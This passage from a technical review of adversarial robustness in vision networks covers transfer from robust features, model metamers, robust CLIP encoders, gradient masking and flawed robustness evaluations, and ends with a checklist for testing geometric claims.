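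The large CIFAR gains probably come from image resolution. Salman and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR images from 32 pixels wide to 224, the networks' input width. The enlarged images lack the fine detail that a standard network has learned to use. Enlargement also multiplies the ℓ2 distance between two images by about seven, so a network trained to ignore fairly large changes can still distinguish the classes.

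To test this, Salman and colleagues shrank the images in every dataset to 32 pixels and enlarged them again. The other datasets then behaved much like CIFAR. On Caltech-256, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 42.7% with standard features to 59.8% with robust features trained at a budget of 3. With the original images, the same switch had lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 75.4%.

Salman and colleagues think that robustness helps transfer while the accompanying loss of ImageNet accuracy hurts it. When they trained six other architectures at a fixed budget of 3, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better to CIFAR-10. A method that made robust networks more accurate on clean images might therefore improve transfer.

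Robust features may be most useful when labelled images are scarce. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) produced 14,400 fine-tuned networks from one standard and three robust ResNet-50s, using subsets of six datasets and varying the number of images and retrained layers. With three blocks of layers retrained, the network with an ℓ2 training budget of 3 beat the standard one on all six datasets, especially when there were few target images. It also learned the new tasks in fewer passes.

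The benefit was largest for house numbers and handwritten Japanese characters, which look least like ImageNet photographs. Terzi and colleagues likewise found that frozen robust features helped more when the new task was less similar to the original one. Transfer also depends on the attack used in training. Utrera and colleagues got better transfer from the ℓ2 network than from two ℓ∞ networks, and they mention an earlier ℓ∞-trained network that transferred to CIFAR worse than a standard one.

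### Whether people recognise what the network treats as equal

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used inversion in an experiment with human participants. They adjusted white noise until it produced nearly the same activations at a chosen layer of a network as a natural image did. They called the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. They accepted a metamer only if its activations matched the original image's far more closely than those of random image pairs, and the network gave both the same class.

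About 20 people in each experiment sorted natural images and metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Metamers from the last layers of standard networks often looked like noise, and people did little better than guessing. The networks still classified these metamers as accurately as the natural images.

Every version of adversarial training that Feather and colleagues tried made metamers significantly more recognisable. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not. But late-layer metamers from robust networks remained harder to recognise than natural images. The 16-way choice makes this gap look smaller than it is, because people can pick the right category even when an image is severely distorted.

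More robust networks didn't reliably have more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but the one that filtered out fine detail before shrinking its internal images had much more recognisable metamers. The level of robustness alone therefore doesn't explain why adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable.

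People tended to recognise a network's metamers when other networks also recognised them, which suggests that much of the mismatch with human perception is specific to each network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this. It matched images to several networks at once, which could produce natural-looking, recognisable metamers even at late layers for groups of convolutional networks, both standard and robust.

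### Larger encoders and robust pretraining

Many vision systems now build on encoders such as CLIP, which are trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP and DINO, an encoder that learns without labels, on attacked ImageNet images with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They used either FARE or TeCoA, which trains on class labels.

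They then tested the encoders on NIGHTS, a dataset in which people chose which of two images looked more like a reference image. An encoder's answer counts as correct if it places the same image closer to the reference:

| Encoder | Original | After FARE | After TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 81.7% | 87.2% | 89.1% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 85.1% | 91.1% | 91.0% |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | 90.2% | 90.9% | – |

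These results are on clean images, so adversarial training improved the match with human judgement even without an attack at test time. The attacks used in training must have caused FARE's improvement, because without them its loss would start at zero and the encoder would not change. TeCoA's gains could come partly from the labels.

DINO already agreed well with people and gained only 0.7 points, but it gained 2.9 on a second dataset, which contains distorted image patches. Further fine-tuning on human judgements made the robust CLIP encoders about as accurate as DreamSim, a specialised similarity measure. The advantage on clean images may therefore matter most when human judgements are not available for training.

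Engstrom and colleagues' inversion result also holds for CLIP. Croce and colleagues started from a plain grey image and recovered recognisable content from the robust encoder, but only noise from the original. The robust encoder was also useful for detecting unsafe images by their similarity to known ones. Its accuracy was close to the original's on clean images and 75% under an attack of 8/255, compared with less than 40% for the alternatives.

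Croce and colleagues present the improvement on clean similarity judgements as an exception to the usual loss of clean performance. This improvement is not evidence that larger encoders transfer better to new classification tasks after adversarial training, and Khodabandeh and colleagues found that FARE can reduce clean accuracy on such tasks.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified transformer that learns each new task from labelled examples in its input, without changing its weights. For data drawn from normally distributed clusters, adversarial pretraining makes it an optimal robust learner even when those examples are clean, while standard pretraining does not, even with unlimited data. Developers could then do adversarial training once and pass the robustness on to many tasks, but the same theory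 shows that clean accuracy can suffer however much data is available.

### Agreement with human vision

Better similarity judgements don't imply that robust networks process images as people do. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 118 vision models on 106 benchmarks, including recordings from primate visual cortex and tests of human behaviour. It measured robustness using AutoAttack with budgets up to 1/255. A model's average match to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy. Its average match to human behaviour explained 7%, and only under the weakest attack.

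Scores on many individual behavioural benchmarks were negatively correlated with robustness under the stronger attacks. Tests of whether a model relies on shape over texture were among the few strong positive predictors. The models differ in many ways besides their training, so these correlations don't isolate the effect of adversarial training. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) also describes the evidence as mixed, citing research in which robust models and people made different errors.

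Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, created images that robust classifiers label differently. For each pair drawn from four strong ImageNet networks, they adjusted the inputs to an image generator until one network classified the image as, for example, a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of 1,008 images. Each network's label matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time.

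The design guarantees an average near 50%, because the two networks always choose opposite labels and every human answer matches exactly one of them. But the four networks did not have to score about the same. In simulations, a network with human-like category boundaries scored about 86%, which lowered the other networks' scores, and none of the real networks came close to 86%.

Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the images. These networks' responses matched those of individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants' responses matched one another's 81.3% of the time. The more robust networks did not match participants more closely.

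The comparison included no standard networks, so these figures measure the remaining gap, not how much adversarial training has narrowed it. Other evidence suggests that adversarial training does help. Reznik and colleagues describe earlier experiments on small images in which people usually agreed with the robust network when it and a standard network disagreed. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a finding that attacks computed on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks computed on standard ones, so the changes that affect robust networks are more often ones that people notice.

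### A simpler set of features

Much of this evidence also fits a more modest explanation, that adversarial training makes networks rely more on coarse shapes and less on fine detail, which helps on some tests. The largest transfer gains came from blurry images, and accuracy on textures fell as the training budget rose. Utrera and colleagues' robust network did better than the standard one on objects shown at low resolution or with fine detail filtered out. It also scored 20.1% on ImageNet pictures repainted with misleading textures, compared with 11.4% for the standard network. Reconstructions built from coarse shapes would also look more sensible to people than ones built from faint, noise-like patterns.

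Smoothing doesn't fully explain the difference between robust and standard networks, though. When Feather and colleagues made the search for metamers favour smooth images, a standard network's metamers became easier to recognise but remained harder to recognise than an adversarially trained network's. Training on repainted pictures, which discourages reliance on texture, did not make metamers more recognisable. Salman and colleagues found that networks trained this way also transferred less well than robust ones.

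A robust representation can thus be better for one purpose and worse for another:

| Sense of quality | Verdict on robust networks |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy on the original task | Usually worse, and increasingly so at larger training budgets |
| Reconstruction of visible content | Much better, including in CLIP |
| Transfer with frozen features | Much better on enlarged low-resolution images; little or no gain on most others, and often a loss at large budgets |
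| Transfer with full fine-tuning | Small gains at well-chosen budgets |
| Learning from few labelled images | Better in tests with ResNet-50 |
| Recognisable metamers | Better, but still short of natural images |
| Judging which images look alike | Better in CLIP, with smaller gains in DINO |
| Agreement with people on contested images | Probably better than standard networks, but well below agreement between people |

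## Where internal geometry misjudges robustness

A network can have steady, well-separated representations and still fail under a strong attack. Sometimes the geometric measure omits something that affects the label. In other cases the attack was too weak to move the representations, or the measurement was sound but the conclusion concerned different conditions. For example, the apparent ranking reversal among the 48 MNIST networks came from comparing accuracy under one attack with displacement under another.

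### Loss curves at one budget, accuracy at another

Durgule trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. One version was standard and two were robust, with ℓ∞ training budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Durgule then attacked each network with 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.1 and recorded the loss at every step. The curves for the two robust networks were very similar, ending at mean losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Yet when the attack budget was 0.2, their accuracies differed by nearly 60 percentage points:

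| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack budget 0.1 | Attack budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained at 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Trained at 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The two networks are almost equally accurate under attacks at 0.1, so we would expect their loss curves at that level to be similar. Durgule mistakenly compares these curves with accuracy at 0.2 and concludes that loss curves don't reliably distinguish levels of robustness.

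Durgule also recorded attacks at 0.2 but presents curves only for 0.1. The loss of the network trained at 0.1 must be considerably higher at 0.2. When a network misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that image is at least ln 2, or 0.69. At 0.2, this network misclassifies about nine in ten of the images it got right before the attack, so its mean loss is roughly 0.63 or more.

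Another of Durgule's measures does fail to track robustness at a matched budget. It compares the gradient's direction from one attack step to the next, with 1 meaning no change. At the first step, it averaged 0.758 in the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 in the one trained at 0.2, although their accuracies at that budget were within three points of each other.

Durgule prefers to count the steps before the label changes. But at 0.1, roughly 85% and 89% of the initially correct images in the two networks keep their label throughout the attack, so this count can't separate the networks by much either. The three measures describe the loss, its gradient or the label, not distance in latent space, but the same mismatch of budgets could just as easily mislead someone who measured latent displacement.

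### Pushing the classes apart

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that small perturbations work mainly because different classes lie close together in feature space. They gave each class a trainable centre and added this term to the ordinary loss, at the output and at several hidden layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{PC} = \sum_i \Big\{ \|f_i - w_{y_i}\| - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq y_i}\big(\|f_i - w_j\| + \|w_{y_i} - w_j\|\big)\Big\}$$

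Here $f_i$ is the representation of image *i*, $w_{y_i}$ is the centre of its class, and *k* is the number of classes. The first distance pulls images towards their own centre, and the others push images and centres away from the rest.

The justification for the method is a version of the safe-radius argument. If an attack can move a representation by at most λ, and samples from different classes are more than 2λ apart, the attack can't move a sample into another class's region. The argument is correct, but the term added to the loss depends only on representations and class centres and does nothing to limit λ. Training can also lower the term by enlarging the features. Once the term is negative, doubling every feature and every centre makes it twice as negative, but displacement under attack doubles too, so the network is no safer.

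Mustafa and colleagues illustrated the result with two-dimensional plots in which an image attacked with PGD stayed in its own class's region. They reported 46.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at a budget of 0.03, just below 8/255. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein list a reported accuracy of 32.32% for the network they tested, which was probably a different version. AutoAttack reduced that network's accuracy to 0.28%.

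For almost every test image, the original attack had missed a perturbation within the budget that moved the representation out of its class's region. The plots may well have been accurate for the perturbations they showed. Conversely, TRADES networks can be robust without neural collapse.

### Gradient masking

PGD can miss such perturbations when the gradient is uninformative, a problem known as gradient masking. One cause is easy to see from the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss:

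$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (-1 + p_y)\,\nabla_x s_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x s_i$$

The *s* terms are the class scores, and the *p* terms are the probabilities computed from them. When the network is nearly certain, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so both parts of the gradient are nearly zero.

Multiplying every score by 100 pushes a network's predicted probabilities much closer to 0 or 1 without changing any predicted label or decision boundary. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, $p_y$ rounds to 1 once the correct class's score leads by about 17. Once it leads by about 100, the other probabilities round to zero and the computed gradient is exactly zero.

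Croce and Hein found that nearly every entry of the gradient was zero in a CIFAR-10 network from Atzmon and colleagues. Dividing the network's scores by a constant before the attack made PGD much more effective. For AutoAttack, they designed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. It divides the difference between the correct class's score and the highest other score by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores overall, so any common factor cancels.

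Gradient masking makes a representation look stable. If the gradient is exactly zero, so is its sign, and PGD never leaves its random starting point. The "attacked" images are just clean images with a little random noise, so displacement will be small, neighbour recovery high and CKA close to 1. These measurements are correct for the images PGD produced, but they are weak evidence of how the representation would respond to a better attack.

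The separate parts of AutoAttack show how much the choice of attack matters. The table also includes a feature-scattering network from Zhang and Wang, who perturbed training images so as to scatter their features:

| Network | Clean | Reported under attack | PGD, cross-entropy loss | PGD, scale-free loss | Square Attack (no gradients) | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues | 89.16% | 32.32% | 8.16% | 1.13% | 33.91% | 0.28% |
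| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 55.28% | 53.10% | 59.43% | 53.08% |
| PGD training | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

The budget was 0.031 for the TRADES network and Atzmon and colleagues' network, and 8/255 for the others. Both PGD columns use AutoAttack's automatic step sizes.

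A common sign of gradient masking is that an attack without gradients beats one that uses them. Atzmon and colleagues' network shows this sign, with 47.99% accuracy under Square Attack and 79.67% under PGD with the usual loss. Mustafa and colleagues' network does not, since PGD with the usual loss lowers its accuracy far more than Square Attack does. They had reported that their defence didn't mask gradients. But the network still wasn't robust, and better step sizes alone took its accuracy well below the reported figure.

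Measures that don't use attacks can fail for a related reason. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, a score that estimates how large a perturbation must be to change the label. CLEVER estimates the steepest local slope of the score gap from gradients sampled around an image, then divides the gap by that slope. This resembles the safe-radius calculation, applied to the whole network. Multiplying the scores by 100 doesn't affect CLEVER, because the gap and the slope grow by the same factor.

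CLEVER, which estimates a safe distance from sampled slopes, can overestimate robustness when a network's output changes in steps. If a network first rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, its output is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the rounding points. Nearly all the sampled slopes are then zero, so the estimated safe distance is infinite, even though a tiny change to a pixel near a rounding point could still change the label. Goodfellow (2018) demonstrated this problem in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. The measure itself is at fault here because it treats an estimate of the steepest slope as an upper limit.

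### Tying clean and attacked outputs together

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tried to make the class scores (logits) of a clean image and its attacked version similar. They added a penalty to the loss on clean images:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, D\big(f(x), f(x+\delta^*)\big)$$

Here $f$ gives the scores, $D$ is a distance between them, and $\delta^*$ is the training perturbation. On ImageNet, with a very large ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy under a targeted attack, which aims for a particular wrong label. They reported 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training.

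Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the models released with the code. Raising the PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the models gave the attackers' target label 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack lowered accuracy to 0.1%. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said their published figures came from other, unreleased models, so the published 27.9% and the 0.6% may not describe the same network.

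Plots of the loss around test images showed why extra attack steps mattered. In some places, logit pairing had lowered the loss close to the image and made the surrounding surface bumpier, so PGD needed more steps to reach a wrong label. A short attack would therefore have found similar scores for clean and attacked images, which the penalty was meant to produce, but it would not have shown that the scores stayed similar across the whole perturbation budget.

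TRADES also penalises differences between outputs, and its accuracy fell by only about three points under AutoAttack, so such a penalty is not a problem in itself. But TRADES trains on the perturbation that most changes the output, whereas the logit-pairing code trained on targeted attacks, which are easier to resist. The datasets and perturbation budgets also differed, so the comparison doesn't identify a single cause.

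### Robustness that disappears with more steps

The number of attack steps can change the ranking of networks even when no one has designed a defence. Huang and colleagues had seen ViT-B/16 lose most of its accuracy between ten and 200 steps, so they looked for something in the short attack that would predict such drops. Accuracy after ten steps did not predict them. Across the 42 encoders, its rank correlation with the later loss of accuracy was −0.006, where 1 or −1 would mean a perfect relationship.

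They therefore split each image's margin after the attack into parts:

$$m = \lambda + \kappa - 1 - \rho$$

λ, κ and ρ are measured in units of the largest drop in margin predicted from the gradient at the clean image. λ is the clean margin, κ is how far the actual drop from a single step falls short of that prediction, and ρ, called drift, is the additional drop from PGD. If the clean margin is 1.5, a single step removes 0.7, and PGD removes another 0.4, then κ is 0.3, ρ is 0.4, and the image keeps its label with a remaining margin of 0.4.

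When the attack grew from ten steps to 200, 17 of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy. Drift after ten steps had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the loss in accuracy. The 11 encoders with the highest drift were all among those 17. Picking 11 encoders by their accuracy after ten steps found five of the 17, about as many as a random choice would.

Huang and colleagues also measured how tightly images clustered by class in 40 of the encoders, using NC1, which is lower when clusters are tighter. Encoders with tighter clusters tended to show more drift (the rank correlation between NC1 and drift was −0.49). The correlation is moderate, and these encoders differ in many other ways, but it doesn't support treating tight clusters as a sign of robustness.

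Reducing drift isn't enough if the clean margin also shrinks. The transformer Swin-B was fine-tuned in two ways. A method that makes the loss more nearly linear around each image cut the median drift by 1.02 but also cut the clean margin by 0.60, and the share of images that kept their labels under 50-step PGD rose by only 7.5 percentage points. The other method cut drift by just 0.54 but preserved the margin, and the share rose by 25.7 points. Comparing the two networks only by how well-behaved the loss had become would have favored the less robust one.

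Four robust encoders, including a version of CLIP, lost no accuracy between ten steps and 200. They differed from standard encoders of the same design mainly in having a much larger λ. Since λ is the ratio of margin to gradient, the increase could come from a larger margin or a smaller gradient. The test was also easy for them, because its ℓ2 budget of 0.25 is a twelfth of the 3 that researchers often use on ImageNet.

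### Representations that stay still when the picture changes

Small displacement of a network's representations can be a fault even when the attack is strong and the measurement is accurate. Adversarial training trains a network to give the same label to every image within the perturbation budget, and some of those images may show something else. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any picture a uniform mid-grey. A network whose representations never moved under that attack would have to give every picture the same representation.

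*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) named the problem and demonstrated it by changing what an image showed without changing a network's output. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to handwritten digits. Human labellers assigned the changed digits to a new class, but robust networks kept the original label. Some of those networks were wrong even though they came with a valid proof that no perturbation of that size could change their answer.

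Perturbation budgets for photographs are usually much smaller, but Bartoldson and colleagues found that the problem persists to some extent in attacked CIFAR-10 images. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) show a ship that a robust network calls a car after a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.12, and they say a person could make the same mistake at first glance. A horse with a slightly larger perturbation, 1.2, is still clearly a horse, so no single distance in pixel space separates harmless changes from those that alter what the image shows.

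Displacement can't detect this because it uses no information about what the altered image shows. The steadier of two representations is therefore not necessarily the better one.

### Geometric training that holds up

The safe-radius argument is a good reason to shape representations directly. It implies that a method that actually limited displacement, without shrinking the margin proportionally, would make a network more robust. The failures above came from methods that left displacement uncontrolled or controlled it only against weak attacks.

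FARE, which directly penalises movement in a CLIP encoder's representations, is probably the best example. Schlarmann and colleagues introduced it in *Robust CLIP* (2024) and tested image classification with AutoAttack's two versions of PGD. The encoders remained substantially more robust than the original CLIP. Huang and colleagues note that the tests used only 1,000 images per dataset because the attacks require so much computation. Even so, one of the attacks uses the scale-free loss that exposed weaknesses in several of the defences in the table.

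The evidence for the layer-by-layer method of Ren and colleagues is much weaker, because their main tests used only FGSM and random noise, on networks with three hidden layers. Accuracy fell more slowly in deeper layers, and the classes in an attacked two-digit version of MNIST stayed clustered, although they became crowded near the boundary. But the hidden units use tanh, which is almost flat for large inputs. If the penalty on distances pushes units into that flat range, the gradients will shrink and FGSM will look weaker than it should. A many-step attack with a scale-free loss would help show whether this happened.

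Singh and colleagues tested their projection-removal method far more thoroughly, with FGSM, PGD of up to 100 steps, an optimisation-based attack and AutoAttack, all at 8/255. They added it to MART, an existing variant of adversarial training. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Dataset and network | MART | With projection removal | Best other method listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 47.49% | 49.14% | 50.50% |
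| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 25.13% | 26.31% | 25.82% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 44.98% | 48.35% | 50.54% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 51.10% | 51.33% | 53.54% |

The method improves on MART every time and has the best result on CIFAR-100. It is less clear that separating the classes causes the improvement. For each image, the method finds the nearest example from another class and is meant to remove the part of the image's scores that points towards it. With *z* for the image's scores and $z^*$ for the neighbour's, the published formula is

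$$\tilde z = z - \lambda\,\frac{\langle z, z^*\rangle}{\|z\|^2}\,z = \Big(1 - \lambda\,\frac{\langle z, z^*\rangle}{\|z\|^2}\Big) z.$$

The subtracted vector points along *z* itself, not along the neighbour, so the operation multiplies all of the image's scores by the same number and doesn't turn them away from the other class. With λ at 0.001, as in the experiments, and a neighbour with similar scores, the image's scores shrink by about 0.1%.

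Singh and colleagues prove that this lowers the Lipschitz constant of the last layer, but it also lowers the margin by the same factor, so the image is no further from the boundary. Unless their code differs from the formula, the improvement probably comes from other parts of the training or from variation between runs. They took the baseline figures from earlier publications. On CIFAR-100, they report higher accuracy under 100-step PGD (32.34%) than under 20-step PGD (31.55%), although a longer attack should reduce accuracy at least as much.

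### Distance to the boundary in image space

Robustness depends on the distance in pixel values, not in latent space, from an image to the nearest misclassified image. Two networks can have the same safe radius in latent space but very different robustness if the layers below the readout differ in their sensitivity to pixel changes.

Paiton and colleagues measured distances in image space for standard and robust CIFAR-10 networks, the latter trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The results for the first direction in ResNet-50 show how far training moved the boundaries:

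| ℓ2 length of perturbation | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, standard | 95.3% | 51.4% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy, robust | 90.8% | 86.3% | 79.9% | 65.4% | 36.3% | 2.7% |

A search like this can miss a shorter perturbation, so the true distances may be smaller. But Croce and Hein tested what appears to be the same robust network with AutoAttack and found 69.2% accuracy at 0.5 on the full test set. That is close to 65.4%, given that Paiton and colleagues used only 100 images.

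The standard network has nearby boundaries in many directions. For nearly nine in ten images, the label became wrong within a distance of 0.25 even along the tenth direction. In the robust network, no image had a boundary that close beyond the third direction. Distances to the boundary also grew smoothly as the researchers added directions, which counts against the idea that adversarial examples sit in rare, narrow pockets.

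Decision boundaries were also flatter after adversarial training, especially near adversarial examples. To measure curvature, Paiton and colleagues had to replace the networks' ReLU units with a smoother function. When a boundary is flat, the gradient at the clean image points more accurately toward the nearest wrong label. This may help explain why the four robust encoders lost no further accuracy when PGD ran for 200 steps.

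Paiton and colleagues repeated the measurements with a much larger network, WideResNet-70-16. The two standard networks had similar boundary distances. The larger robust network had more distant boundaries than the smaller robust one, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between standard and robust networks. They conclude that training method matters more than architecture. This is a reasonable reading, but the comparison included only two architectures and used different adversarial training settings for each.

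Greater distance didn't make the neighbouring classes more sensible. In the smaller robust network, the wrong labels found around an image were more varied for eight of the ten classes, and the paper describes them as less related in meaning to the correct label. But the 50 directions also extend further from the image in a robust network, so they may simply reach more classes.

### Checking a geometric claim

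Most of these errors would show up if a study of latent structure included a few extra measurements:

1. Measure representations on perturbations from a strong attack, and report accuracy on those same perturbations. If accuracy is still falling as the number of steps grows, the displacement figures aren't final either.
2. Attack every network at the same budgets, with at least one above the training budget, and compare geometry with accuracy only at the same budget.
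3. Report how much the attack really changed the images. PGD usually starts from random noise that changes each pixel by half the budget on average, so an average that stays near half may mean that the attack never left its starting point.
4. Report the margin before and after the attack, or compare each displacement with the image's safe radius.
5. Use several measures, including one that follows individual images and one that uses labels.
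6. At large budgets, ask people whether the attacked images still show the original class. If they don't, a representation that hasn't moved is a mistake.
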